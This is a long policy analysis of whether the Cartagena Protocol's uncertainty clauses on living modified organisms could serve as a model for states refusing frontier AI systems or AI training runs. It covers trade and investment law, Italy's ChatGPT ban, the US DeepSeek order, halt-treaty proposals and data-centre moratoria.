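In 2018 Peruvian inspectors found traces of genetically modified alfalfa in a lot of ordinary seed from Chile, and the shipment was sent back. The CBD Secretariat's table records this as an accidental movement, not a refusal. Nobody had applied to import modified alfalfa, and Chile is not a Party to the Protocol. Peru seems to have been enforcing a national ban, without judging how much was known about the risk.

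Other countries had similar bans. In the second round, two African Parties reported a full moratorium on introducing LMOs, and an Eastern European Party reported almost no movements of LMOs because of a moratorium on releasing them. Another Party had banned imports since 2000, three years before the Protocol took effect. A Western Party outside the EU banned all releases of LMOs into the environment and imported them only for food, feed or processing.

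Moratoria also distort the figures on individual refusals. A company has no reason to notify a country that will certainly reject its seed, so the most restrictive governments may report no notifications and no prohibitions, the same figures as a small country that no seed company has approached.

### Whether national law does the real work

One view is that the clauses add little in practice, because governments refuse LMOs under their own laws and would do so without the Protocol. The most direct evidence comes from the European Union, which told the Secretariat that it applies its own legislation "instead of the Protocol's AIA [advance informed agreement] procedure". European governments had also blocked new approvals before the Protocol existed. Türkiye's filing under Article 14(4) also supports this view, as does a Latin American or Caribbean Party's statement that its regulatory system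 is "more specific than the mechanisms proposed in the Protocol".

A legal argument also supports the view. A state needs a treaty's permission to keep a product out only if another commitment obliges it to let the product in. For most countries, those commitments are in trade agreements, which the clauses do not clearly override. Under the Protocol, a government has little need for the clauses unless an exporter objects that the science is incomplete.

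Defenders of the clauses can reply that the treaty helped shape national law. Article 2 of the Protocol obliges every Party to take legal measures to carry it out, and many countries had no biosafety law when they joined. By the end of 2011, 83 of the 143 reporting Parties had adopted measures for advance informed agreement. Some governments had drawn up their national frameworks with support from the United Nations Environment Programme and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund. Among the Parties compared, the number with at least one biosafety law rose by ten between the second and fourth rounds of reporting. The latest tabulation, the Biosafety Clearing-House's *CPB*, covers 149 fifth-round reports, in which 64 Parties described their national measures as fully in place and 69 as partially in place.

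These numbers are good evidence that the Protocol led governments to legislate, but poor evidence that its two uncertainty clauses shaped national law. To show that, someone would have to compare statutes with the wording of Article 10(6) and then find refusals that relied on the borrowed words. The influence is most plausible in countries that wrote their first biosafety law after 2000, and least plausible in the EU.

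Developing-country negotiators wanted the clauses, but many of the countries they wanted them for lacked the laws to apply them. In the 2020 comparison, 30 per cent of African Parties and 8 per cent of those in Latin America and the Caribbean had their measures fully in place. For governments without such laws, the rule that silence is not consent probably did more than the uncertainty clauses, because it requires no law, assessor or decision.

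The other reply is that the clauses deter challenges. An exporter who knows that incomplete science is not grounds for objecting to a decision may not bother to complain, in which case the clauses would be having an effect that goes unrecorded. Challenges under the Protocol were rare. By the end of 2011 only seven Parties had received a request to review a decision, and four reported that they had reviewed and changed one. The complaining countries in both trade cases were outside the Protocol, as one would also expect if the clauses discouraged complaints between Parties.

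Each of these facts has a simpler explanation than deterrence. Few governments had made any decisions, fewer had refused an import, and Article 12 gives exporters only narrow grounds for requesting a review. Most of the large exporters of GM crops stayed outside the Protocol, so they were the likely complainants whatever the clauses provided. A company may also accept a refusal because the market is small. The clauses may have deterred challenges, but so far nobody can tell whether they did or whether there was too little to challenge.

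The recorded decisions better fit the view that governments rely mainly on national law. The clauses may still be useful, since an official drafting a refusal may feel safer because Article 10(6) exists, and a minister may find it easier to withstand pressure from an exporting country. Evidence for this would come from the reasons governments send to applicants. The national report form already has a question on whether a government gave reasons for a prohibition. Adding a question on whether those reasons included insufficient scientific information would produce the first usable count of such cases.

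## Whether a similar clause could let states refuse frontier AI systems

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability, together with the software people use to access it. No treaty expressly gives a state the right to keep out such a system because its effects are uncertain. Governments that refuse living modified organisms (LMOs) seem to rely mainly on their own laws, and the few that have restricted AI systems have done the same.

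### What existing AI treaty proposals borrow from

Proposals for AI treaties mostly draw on fields other than biosafety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists precedents that scholars have used, including the civil aviation organisation, the climate science panel, the CERN physics laboratory and various arms control treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023. Its abstract, posted as *New AI safety treaty paper out*, recommends a threshold of computing power above which development would require rigorous oversight.

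*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses uncertainty to justify a duty on every party. Under its Article I, states may not permit work that materially advances towards artificial superintelligence, "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce" it. Article 10(6) of the Protocol only gives an individual importing state permission to decide, and it may decide either way.

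ETC Group, a campaign organisation, asks whether AI-designed biology undermines the Protocol's safeguards. In that discussion AI is a tool for making organisms, and the organisms, rather than the AI systems, cross the border.

No published AI proposal appears to be modeled on the uncertainty clauses or advance informed agreement. The comparison below is therefore original, and the sample clause has no official standing.

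### A specimen clause

> 1. A developer shall notify the Party of import before first making a frontier AI system available in its territory, and shall supply the system's safety test results.
> 2. The Party shall assess the system from the available evidence, or rely on another body's assessment, and decide within 90 days whether to approve, restrict or refuse the system.
> 3. If the assessment identifies a way the system could seriously harm life, health or essential services in the Party's territory, insufficient knowledge of how likely or how great the harm would be shall not prevent the Party from restricting or refusing the system.
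> 4. The Party shall publish its reasons and the evidence that would change its decision, and apply the same test to domestic systems. A refusal lapses after twelve months unless a new assessment supports its renewal.

"Making available" would include giving access over the internet, publishing a model for download, and selling a product that contains one.

Paragraph 3 serves the same purpose as Article 10(6). It uses "restricting or refusing" instead of the Protocol's "taking a decision", which avoids the argument over whether a right to decide includes a right to refuse. It also requires the state to identify a route to harm, as Böckenförde's strict reading of "extent" does. The threshold of serious harm comes from the Rio Declaration. Without that threshold, a state could refuse almost any software, since nearly all software can do some small harm. Paragraph 4 makes refusals provisional,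 as Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement does.

| Element | Protocol, for seed | Specimen clause |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered | Any LMO, under a biological definition | Systems at or near the highest capability |
| What is protected | Biodiversity, taking human health into account | Life, health and essential services |
| Who notifies | The exporting state or the exporter | The developer |
| Who assesses | The Party of import, which can make the exporter do it | The Party of import or a body it relies on |
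| Minimum evidence | Insufficient knowledge of the extent of potential harm | An identified route to serious harm, and insufficient knowledge of its likelihood or size |
| Time to decide | 270 days, with pauses | 90 days |
| Duration of a refusal | No limit | Twelve months, renewable |

A system that was at the frontier in January may be ordinary by December, which complicates the comparison in the first row. Whether a maize kernel is an LMO does not depend on what other companies release later. A treaty would need either an expert body to keep a list of covered systems or a rule that a system stays covered once its developer has had to give notice of it.

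### What would count as an import

Most people use frontier systems over the internet, while the model stays on servers abroad. There is no cargo for an inspector to hold, and it is doubtful that anything has been imported in the Protocol's sense. A similar clause for AI would therefore have to regulate the offer of the service. That is workable where the developer has paying customers, because the developer usually knows which country they are in and can cut off access within hours.

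Downloaded weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are closer to seed. Anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model, alter it and pass on copies. As with the sunflower gene, nobody can recall them. Notification fits weights badly because a developer that posts them on a public website is not shipping them to any particular country. The Protocol's separate procedure for grain suits them better. The developer would post a notice and a safety assessment in a shared database, and each state would check the database and decide whether to act. A refusal would then bind companies and public bodies inside the country, but people there could still download the file.

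The third route is a product with a model inside, such as a medical device or an office program. An importer or seller can notify the authority, and sometimes there is a physical object to stop. But the manufacturer can replace the model with a software update, or connect the product to a model on a remote server. A treaty would also need to exclude products that were only made with a frontier system, much as the Protocol excludes refined soybean oil. For example, a medicine that a foreign company designed with a frontier system should not count as an import of the system.

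### Where a served model differs from a shipped organism

The case for precaution before release is strongest when a mistake is permanent, as it can be with modified seed planted near wild relatives or with published model weights. The case is much weaker for hosted systems because the developer can withdraw access, although harm done before then may last. An authority could therefore make more use of trial periods and monitoring for hosted systems.

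Refusing an AI system also protects a country less than refusing a modified organism. A country can keep modified carp out of its rivers if its neighbours keep them out too, but a criminal abroad can still use a refused model to break into its hospitals' computers. The refusal prevents only harm from use inside the country, such as bad medical advice, careless automation in a power company, or crime by residents who cannot bypass the block. Import consent is therefore the wrong instrument for some of the gravest risks that people attribute to frontier AI.

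Local assessment matters less as well, at least for some questions. Unlike the risk from a modified seed, a model's ability to explain how to make a poison does not depend on the local climate or wildlife. Many governments could rely on one competent test, as the SPS Agreement already allows under *EC–Hormones*. The answers to other questions vary by country, including how well a model's safeguards work in the local language and how exposed the country's water and power companies are.

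The developer of a hosted system can also retrain the model, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards without changing the name or the page that users see. While approval of a maize line covers a defined genetic change, approval of an AI system would have to specify the version, the tools and the safeguards. The treaty would also have to settle which changes require a new notice, because requiring one for every change would leave the authority assessing updates continually.

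### How little evidence would be enough

Suppose a developer notifies a small country that it plans to offer a hosted model there. The developer's tests show that the model can find flaws in old industrial software and that its safeguards block nearly all harmful requests in English. The country's water companies run such software, and nobody has tested the safeguards in the national language.

The authority can identify a route to serious harm, since a resident could ask the model for help in attacking a water plant. It has evidence about this particular model, but lacks important information about how often the safeguards would fail for the people who will use it. Together, these would satisfy paragraph 3. The authority could ask for tests in the national language, approve the model only for businesses that verify their users, or refuse it and publish what test result would lead it to reverse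 the refusal.

Under a similar clause, an authority could not justify refusing a frontier AI system only because it was new, just as the government in the carp example could not refuse the fish on that ground alone. It also could not justify refusal by citing an alarming test score while ignoring safeguards that independent testers had found effective. A low score would not rule out refusal, because a test can miss an ability that users later discover, much as a small field trial can miss a real effect.

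AI systems are in one way much easier to test than seed. The developer can give an assessor access from anywhere, and a useful set of tests may take weeks, whereas a field trial takes seasons. However, the full title of METR's November 2026 update describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". If assessors increasingly cannot tell how capable the newest systems are, more refusals would meet the condition of insufficient knowledge, and developers could not easily fix this by supplying more test results.

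### What happens to the frontier in 270 days

The specimen clause allows 90 days instead of the Protocol's 270 because AI is developing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

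If the time horizon of frontier models kept doubling every 3.6 months, or about 109.6 days, it would double about 2.46 times during the 270-day decision period and end up about 5.5 times as long. METR puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, which would become roughly 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. With a sixty-day pause to wait for data, like the one the maize authority took, the period would last 330 days and the increase would be eightfold. Over 90 days, the increase would be about 1.8-fold.

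The result does not depend much on the details of METR's analysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried, though the horizons themselves were much less certain. A 10 per cent error either way in the 3.6-month doubling time would give growth of 4.7 to 6.7 times.

A 5.5-fold increase is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of task length can differ in difficulty, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The easy stretch lies between about 2 and 30 minutes. Current models are well past it, so a further 5.5-fold gain would probably be substantial. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts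 in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends exaggerate what AI does in real work. At 80 per cent success, the horizons he derives from the METR trend are 33 times the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times Google's. He also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The 5.5-fold figure measures task length on a set of mostly software tasks, so it does not imply a 5.5-fold increase in danger.

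If the developer leaves the notified system unchanged, the authority's findings from the first month will still be true in the ninth, but its answer will be less useful. By day 270 the developer may have replaced the system, and people abroad, including those who might attack the country, may be using much stronger ones. Because silence is not consent under the Protocol's rule, a slow ministry would keep out every new system for most of its commercial life without refusing any of them.

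Waiting also lets a country learn from faults found elsewhere. This benefit is larger for AI than for seed, because millions of people abroad use the system in the meantime and many of the faults they find would matter anywhere. A government that cannot test models could reasonably decide to stay some months behind for this reason. It should adopt that delay openly as a policy, because a 270-day procedure would impose it by default.

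### Which trade rules would apply

The WTO decided the dispute over GM crops under the SPS Agreement, which would rarely apply to an AI system. Locks (2023) lists it among WTO agreements with links to AI and other digital products. But the Agreement would not cover a state's refusal of a model over cyberattacks or faulty advice, so the state would not be bound by its duty to assess risk, which the European national bans failed to meet. The refusal would face other tests, which depend on whether the system is a good or a service.

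*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* describes the classification of generative AI as unresolved and as a strategic choice that determines which trade rules apply. A device containing a model is a good, hosted access looks like a service supplied across a border, and downloaded weights could be argued to be either. One law may have to satisfy the rules for both goods and services. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* assesses the EU's AI Act under the WTO's services agreement (GATS) and its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which covers goods.

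The TBT Agreement covers mandatory product requirements and the procedures for checking them. *From Transparency to Standards* (Azevedo, 2025) examines its role as AI regulations multiply. Under Article 2.2, a requirement may not restrict trade more than is necessary for a legitimate objective, and the listed objectives include national security and human health or safety. The state may consider the risks of not meeting the objective, so it can weigh how bad a mistake would be. It must consider the available scientific and technical information, but the article does not require proof of harm. In a dispute, the complaining country normally has to show that a less restrictive measure would have worked. A rule that every medical device with a frontier model must pass a safety assessment would have a good chance of surviving a challenge, but a ban on one company's device would be harder to defend,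 especially under the general WTO rule against import prohibitions.

Whether a state can refuse hosted access depends largely on its commitments under GATS, which requires a member to open a service sector only if it listed that sector in its schedule. A country without a relevant commitment can refuse a hosted model fairly freely, as long as it treats foreign countries alike. Where a commitment exists, the nearest precedent is *US–Gambling*, which Antigua and Barbuda brought over American laws against remote betting. In 2005 the Appellate Body treated a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero, which breached the American commitment. It accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals or public order, but the United States still lost that defence because it had not shown that it applied the ban equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races.

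That ruling is encouraging for a state that wants to refuse an AI system, provided that it restricts similar domestic systems too. It also shows where uncertainty would weaken the state's case. A footnote in GATS limits the public-order exception to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society, and the refusing state has to prove its defence. A state would have difficulty proving such a threat if it could say only that it cannot tell whether the model is dangerous.

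The security exceptions require less evidence but apply to fewer situations. They cover nuclear materials, military supplies, and action in wartime or another emergency in international relations. Bot Populi's *What does trade have to do with AI regulation* calls them "extremely limited" in its comments on a later agreement that adopts them. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel left governments wide discretion over their own security interests but held that it could check whether an emergency existed. A state could more easily use these exceptions against a rival power's model than against an untested one from a friendly country.

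Trade law thus already permits many refusals. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2021) argues that governments should regulate foreign AI, and considers how the WTO agreements could apply to it. The specimen clause would add most where a state has promised to open its market and has only an incomplete assessment to support its concerns. It would help only against other parties to the treaty, however. If the United States, home to several of the leading developers, did not join, a panel that followed *EC–Biotech* would have no duty to consider the clause. Importing states could not count on it in a dispute over American AI systems, just as they cannot count on the Protocol in a dispute over American maize.

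### Refusals that have already happened

Italy made the best-known attempt to refuse a frontier AI system. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, its data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the prohibition and ordered corrective measures, according to a 2026 judgment of the Rome court (Tribunale di Roma). IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that ChatGPT returned after OpenAI agreed to make its privacy policy more visible and to give users a form for keeping their data out of training.

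The Garante continued its investigation and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had not reported the breach to it, identified a legal basis for training on personal data, or run a publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered. It also found that OpenAI had informed users poorly and had no system for checking their age. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma annulled the whole decision. OpenAI had by then set up an Irish subsidiary, so under EU rules the case belonged to the Irish authority. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts only one European fine over generative AI, which no longer stands.

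The judgment concerned the fine and did not affect the emergency power. The court noted that a national authority may still take urgent provisional measures to protect people's rights, even when another country's authority is in charge. The Garante had used a short ban to obtain changes, which is similar to approving an import with conditions under Article 10(3).

In early 2025 the Garante ordered limits on the processing of Italian users' data by the two companies that run DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had drawn millions of downloads within days. The Garante (2026) still put the order first in its review of that year's work. The order applies to the companies' handling of data, so it does not cover someone in Milan who runs DeepSeek's published weights on a private computer and sends the companies no data.

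The United States has gone further for its own offices. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and stop buying them, Stan (2026) reports in *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*. The order, dated 24 July 2026 and made public on 19 October, also covers other firms' tools built on DeepSeek's models. The department issued it under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, saying that data could reach the Chinese government and that the models may hide malware or security flaws. The department has no such power over the military or the intelligence services, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by govt agencies*, and private use remains legal.

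None of these governments refused a system because its general capabilities were uncertain. Italy relied on rights that its residents already had under data protection law. The American order comes closer to refusing on grounds of uncertainty, since "may hide malware" describes a possible harm that the department had not established. But a government choosing software for its own staff is acting as a customer, and the WTO's main rules on goods and services largely exempt government purchasing. These cases would offer little support to a ministry that wanted to keep an untested model from the whole population but had no privacy breach or hostile supplier to cite.

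### Whether the clause would be worth having

The best argument for such a clause is that it would help states that cannot test models themselves, which are probably even more numerous than those that cannot assess a living modified organism. Such a state now has to rely on the developer's claims or improvise a ban under a law written for another purpose. The clause would give it a right to the developer's test results and a legal basis for refusing the system if those results left a serious question open. It would also make the company that knows most about the system responsible for assessing it. A small country could copy a larger one's assessment if somebody published it.

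Developers might reply that they would skip small markets rather than prepare a file for each one. The Protocol's record suggests that this is a real danger, since some organisms are probably absent from some markets because nobody pays for the trials an authority requests. A single notice accepted by every party would reduce the cost, and each national authority could limit its questions to local matters such as language and infrastructure.

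The protectionism objection is stronger for AI than it was for maize. Many governments want national AI companies, and every frontier system has unknown abilities that an official could cite to justify a refusal. Paragraph 4 would help by requiring states to apply the same test to domestic systems. In *US–Gambling*, the United States failed to show that it held domestic suppliers to the same rule as foreign ones. Paragraph 4 would help less in a country whose developers are well behind the frontier, because a rule covering only the most capable systems would in practice cover only foreign ones. Publishing the evidence that would reverse a refusal is a better check, because others could see whether the government kept changing its requirements.

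Refusal also deprives the people it is meant to protect of a system's benefits. A country with few doctors or teachers may gain more from a capable model than a rich country would, and may lose more by waiting. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* observes that India and many countries in the Global South focus on who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. To them, a right to refuse may seem to address other countries' concerns. Supporters can argue that a right to refuse also gives a state bargaining power, as Italy found when OpenAI changed its service to return to the Italian market. But Italy is a large, rich market inside the EU, and it is doubtful that Malawi could do the same unless several countries acted together.

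The most practical objection is that people can evade a refusal by disguising their location to reach a blocked service, downloading weights, or buying a product whose maker does not mention the model inside. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) explains that DeepSeek's models are hard to trace inside third-party products, so even the American government may struggle to enforce its order. States could partly address this by controlling only the use that matters most, as Zimbabwe does by requiring imported GM grain to go to the mill. A state could bar an unassessed system from hospitals, banks and power companies, which it already inspects, without policing students who use one for essays. This would do little against a determined criminal, but it would keep a poorly understood system out of places where an ordinary mistake could hurt many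 people.

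## Whether a similar clause could let states refuse AI training on their territory

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in a building on some state's territory. That state can forbid the training without a treaty's permission, because a government may regulate or ban what people do on its own soil unless it has promised other states otherwise. An OECD paper on the right to regulate describes treaty obligations, such as rules against discriminating by nationality or taking property without compensation, as the "agreed limits" on that freedom. An uncertainty clause for training would therefore matter only where a refusal might break an existing treaty obligation.

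### Promises that could stand in the way

Investment treaties contain the promises most likely to cause trouble for a state that refuses AI training. Many of them let a foreign company claim money directly from a government that has harmed its investment. Wolters Kluwer's *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors* cites a United Nations count of more than 3,000 such treaties. Data centres that technology companies build or lease abroad would qualify as investments under most bilateral treaties, according to BIICL's *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2026), a report from a London institute for international law. A developer that only rents computing power over the internet is in a weaker position, because a tribunal may regard a company with no local presence as a trader rather than an investor.

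Suppose a foreign developer has built a data centre with all the required permits, and the government then refuses to let it train a new model there. The developer could claim a breach of fair and equitable treatment. This standard appears in almost 95 per cent of investment treaties and covers arbitrary decisions and a state's failure to meet expectations it created. The developer could also claim expropriation if the refusal substantially deprived it of the use of its property, but that would be hard to show if the data centre could still run existing models for customers. If the government had let a domestic company train a similar model, the developer would also have a claim for discrimination.

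Tribunals have ruled against states in comparable situations. WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Dispute* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes cases in which a local government refused permits that other authorities had led the investor to expect. Tribunals have also found expropriation where a state withdrew a project's rights under political pressure and could have used a less intrusive measure. Spain faced more than fifty claims after it cut the generous payments it had used to attract renewable energy investors. A government that offered tax breaks for AI data centres and later banned training in them could face similar claims.

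A government that refuses before anyone has built anything takes much less risk, since most investment treaties protect only investments that already exist. Tribunals also give states some discretion over land. In January 2026, one rejected a German investor's €90 million claim against China for evicting it from state-owned land and demolishing its buildings. Law360's *Tribunal Finds Jurisdiction, Rejects German Investor's 90M Euro Claim Against China* (2026) reports that the tribunal wrote that it was not a "municipal zoning" authority.

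It is harder to predict how a tribunal would treat a refusal based on the dangers of AI. McLaughlin (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law*, called the subject "uncharted territory". White & Case, in *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, looks for guidance in disputes over other technologies that governments restricted on security grounds. The best known is Huawei's claim against Sweden, which excluded the company from its 5G networks.

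Services commitments are a smaller obstacle. The WTO's services agreement covers services supplied through a local office or facility, which it calls commercial presence. A country that has opened its computer services without reservations may not cap the number of suppliers or their output. If it banned AI training, the home government of a company that trains models for itself would have a weak complaint, because the company sells no service by training. The home government of a company that rents computing power to developers would have a stronger one, because the ban removes part of that company's market.

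Digital trade chapters limit the conditions a government can set more than its power to refuse. Several forbid governments to demand source code as a condition of selling or using software, though the USMCA lets regulators obtain code for a specific investigation. BIICL adds that a state which requires a foreign AI company to open its models to local authorities before approval may be imposing a "performance requirement", a condition on investment that some recent agreements prohibit. An authority that asked to read the training code could therefore breach a promise that an outright refusal would not, even though asking is the milder measure. *Data as Assets in Foreign Direct Investment* discusses possible claims against China over rules on where companies keep data, but a ban on training does not restrict where data goes.

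### What a clause would add as a defence

States already have some defences against investment claims. Under the police powers doctrine, a state does not breach an investment treaty if it regulates for a genuine public purpose, in good faith, without discrimination and with due process. BIICL thinks tribunals may accept limits on AI where there are "untested risks" or where a state needs to investigate before wider deployment. A government that refused every developer's large training runs for the same published reason would have a respectable case without any new clause.

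The other defences are less useful. Tribunals usually read a treaty's express exceptions narrowly. To plead necessity, a state must prove that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". A government that refuses AI training because it cannot tell what a model will be able to do can hardly prove that the peril is imminent.

A clause modelled on Article 10(6) would give the state an answer to an investor who argued that it had not proved the danger. It would also change what investors could reasonably expect, because a developer that built a data centre after the clause took effect would know that the state might refuse a training run whose results nobody could predict. But the clause would not excuse discrimination, and it would do little to help a government that had promised approval and then changed its mind without new information.

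Such a clause would also not settle who pays when a state refuses. A state that loses at the WTO normally has to change its measure, whereas an investment tribunal can award damages for losses that have already occurred. Investment treaties also require compensation for expropriation, even when it is in the public interest. Words such as "shall not prevent" could therefore permit a refusal but still leave the government owing compensation for the data centre, which might be enough to make a small country give way. The drafters would have to address compensation expressly to avoid the kind of dispute that surrounds existing treaty references to a "right to regulate". The Swiss Institute of Comparative Law (2023) reports that the meaning of these references remains contested, and that on the narrow view they merely reaffirm state sovereignty.

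In one respect, the clause would work better in investment disputes than in trade disputes. The *EC–Biotech* panel did not take the Protocol into account because it did not bind every WTO member. A bilateral investment treaty has only two parties, so a tribunal would have to consider the clause once both had joined the agreement containing it.

### Training as a contained use

The part of the Protocol closest to AI training contains no uncertainty clause. Article 6(2) exempts organisms "destined for contained use" from advance informed agreement if the use meets the importing state's standards. The text reproduced by the Centre for International Law defines contained use as work inside a facility under measures that "effectively limit" the organism's contact with, and impact on, the outside environment. Modified bacteria in a sealed laboratory are a typical case. The importing state may still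 demand a risk assessment and decide how secure its laboratories must be, and the shipment must carry instructions for safe handling.

AI training looks similar to contained use at first, since it takes place in an identifiable building, the unfinished model has no public users, and the host government can send inspectors. If training were treated as contained use, each state would regulate it as it regulates laboratories, and an import clause would apply only once the developer offered the finished system in another country. Similarly, under the Protocol a company can send modified carp to a closed tank abroad without going through the advance informed agreement procedure, but must complete it before first sending them for release into ponds or rivers.

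The comparison is weaker on containment. A tank can hold a carp, but a model is a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. Developers can also connect a model to outside tools during training or use it within the company before release. A model used in either way is not contained in the Protocol's sense, even if the building is secure.

Laboratory staff also usually know which organism they are receiving, whereas a training run creates the thing that may need containing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to do so. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities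 before training it. An authority can examine the developer's plans and security and test the previous model, but it cannot test the new model until it has been trained.

Knowledge of a large training run's potential harms is normally insufficient, which is both a good reason for an uncertainty clause and the main objection to one. If knowledge is always insufficient, states could use the clause to refuse every run, as exporters feared would happen with modified crops. A workable clause would have to require some existing evidence, such as a dangerous ability in the previous model that the new run would probably strengthen.

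The Protocol's rules on escapes may be more useful to copy than its rules on consent. Article 2(2) makes states responsible for the safe "development" of modified organisms, and Article 16(3) requires them to take measures against unintentional movement across borders. Under Article 17, a state that learns of a release likely to do significant harm in other countries must notify them and consult them about the response. An equivalent for AI would oblige a host government to warn others if someone stole a dangerous model. That would help the many countries that have no training to refuse because nobody trains frontier models there.

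### Training in another country

If one government refuses a training run, the developer can carry it out elsewhere, and the finished model can still reach the country that refused. Article 10(6) has the same limit, since it gives the importing state no say over what its neighbours plant. The refusing state does avoid the demand for power and water and the risk of hosting a target for thieves, but it loses the chance to inspect the run.

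Even the leading country would gain little by acting alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down on their own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. It is unsettled whether international law treats training a model as itself a harmful activity that the host state must prevent to protect others.

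### What evidence the halt proposals require

The institute's draft would replace each state's choice with a common prohibition. Training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total would be illegal, and runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach the lower figure and almost two years to reach the higher one. Scher and colleagues set the upper limit slightly below the scale of some leading models of 2025, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system.

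The evidence required depends on the measure:

| Measure in the draft | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Ban on a run above 10²⁴ operations | None about the particular model |
| Refusal of a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | No standard given; American or Chinese inspectors may withhold approval |
| Pause in a run under monitoring | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviour |
| Inspection of a suspected site | "Credible information", and the agreement of the United States and China |
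| Sabotage, seizure or military action | "Credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence that violates the draft's limits |

Article 10(6) lets the importing state decide on each organism, whereas the draft uses uncertainty to justify having no individual decisions on training runs above the upper limit. Below that limit, the draft does not require inspectors to explain why they refuse a run. It also presumes that any unauthorised run over the limits aims at superintelligence, so credible evidence of a large secret run could provide much of the justification for attacking the data centre. The draft extends this to countries outside the agreement, which would still have the legal freedom to decide what happens on their territory but would lose it in practice.

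A party could withdraw after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting it, including a record of solving safety problems over several years and an established consensus that the methods work. The halt would therefore stay in force while experts disagreed, whereas disagreement alone is not enough under Article 10(6).

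The draft has the same opening article as the treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book argues far less fully for two claims that such a treaty needs: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. The criticism is fair, because doubt about when AI becomes dangerous supports caution but does not by itself show that a worldwide ban would work better than a narrower measure.

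Some AI companies have proposed conditional limits. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants frontier developers to prove that their safeguards work before they cross each new capability threshold. This would put the burden of uncertainty on the developer. The Protocol similarly puts part of the burden on the exporter, whom a state can require to assess the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he instead proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside evaluators inside companies, and would set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Neither proposal would give a state that hosts a data centre a separate right to refuse a training run.

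### Limits on data centres already in force

Governments are already stopping the construction of data centres where AI could be trained, though mostly for other reasons. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first American state to pause permits for very large data centres (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found other governors and legislatures hesitant to follow New York. By 4 November, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres, favouring tighter control in 46 of them (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

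| Place | Measure | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Pause of up to one year on permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more | Electricity bills, the grid, the environment and local communities |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | No rezoning or building applications until 30 June 2027 | Land use and time to study possible rules |
| Memphis, Tennessee | Temporary pause while the city works on permanent rules | Electricity, backup generators, cooling and water |
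| Chile | Partial withdrawal of one project's permits | Environmental concerns |
| United States (proposed) | Permanent ban on superintelligence | AI risk |

The last row is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September 2026 and that is not law. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The bill is the only measure in the table that is based on what AI systems might do.

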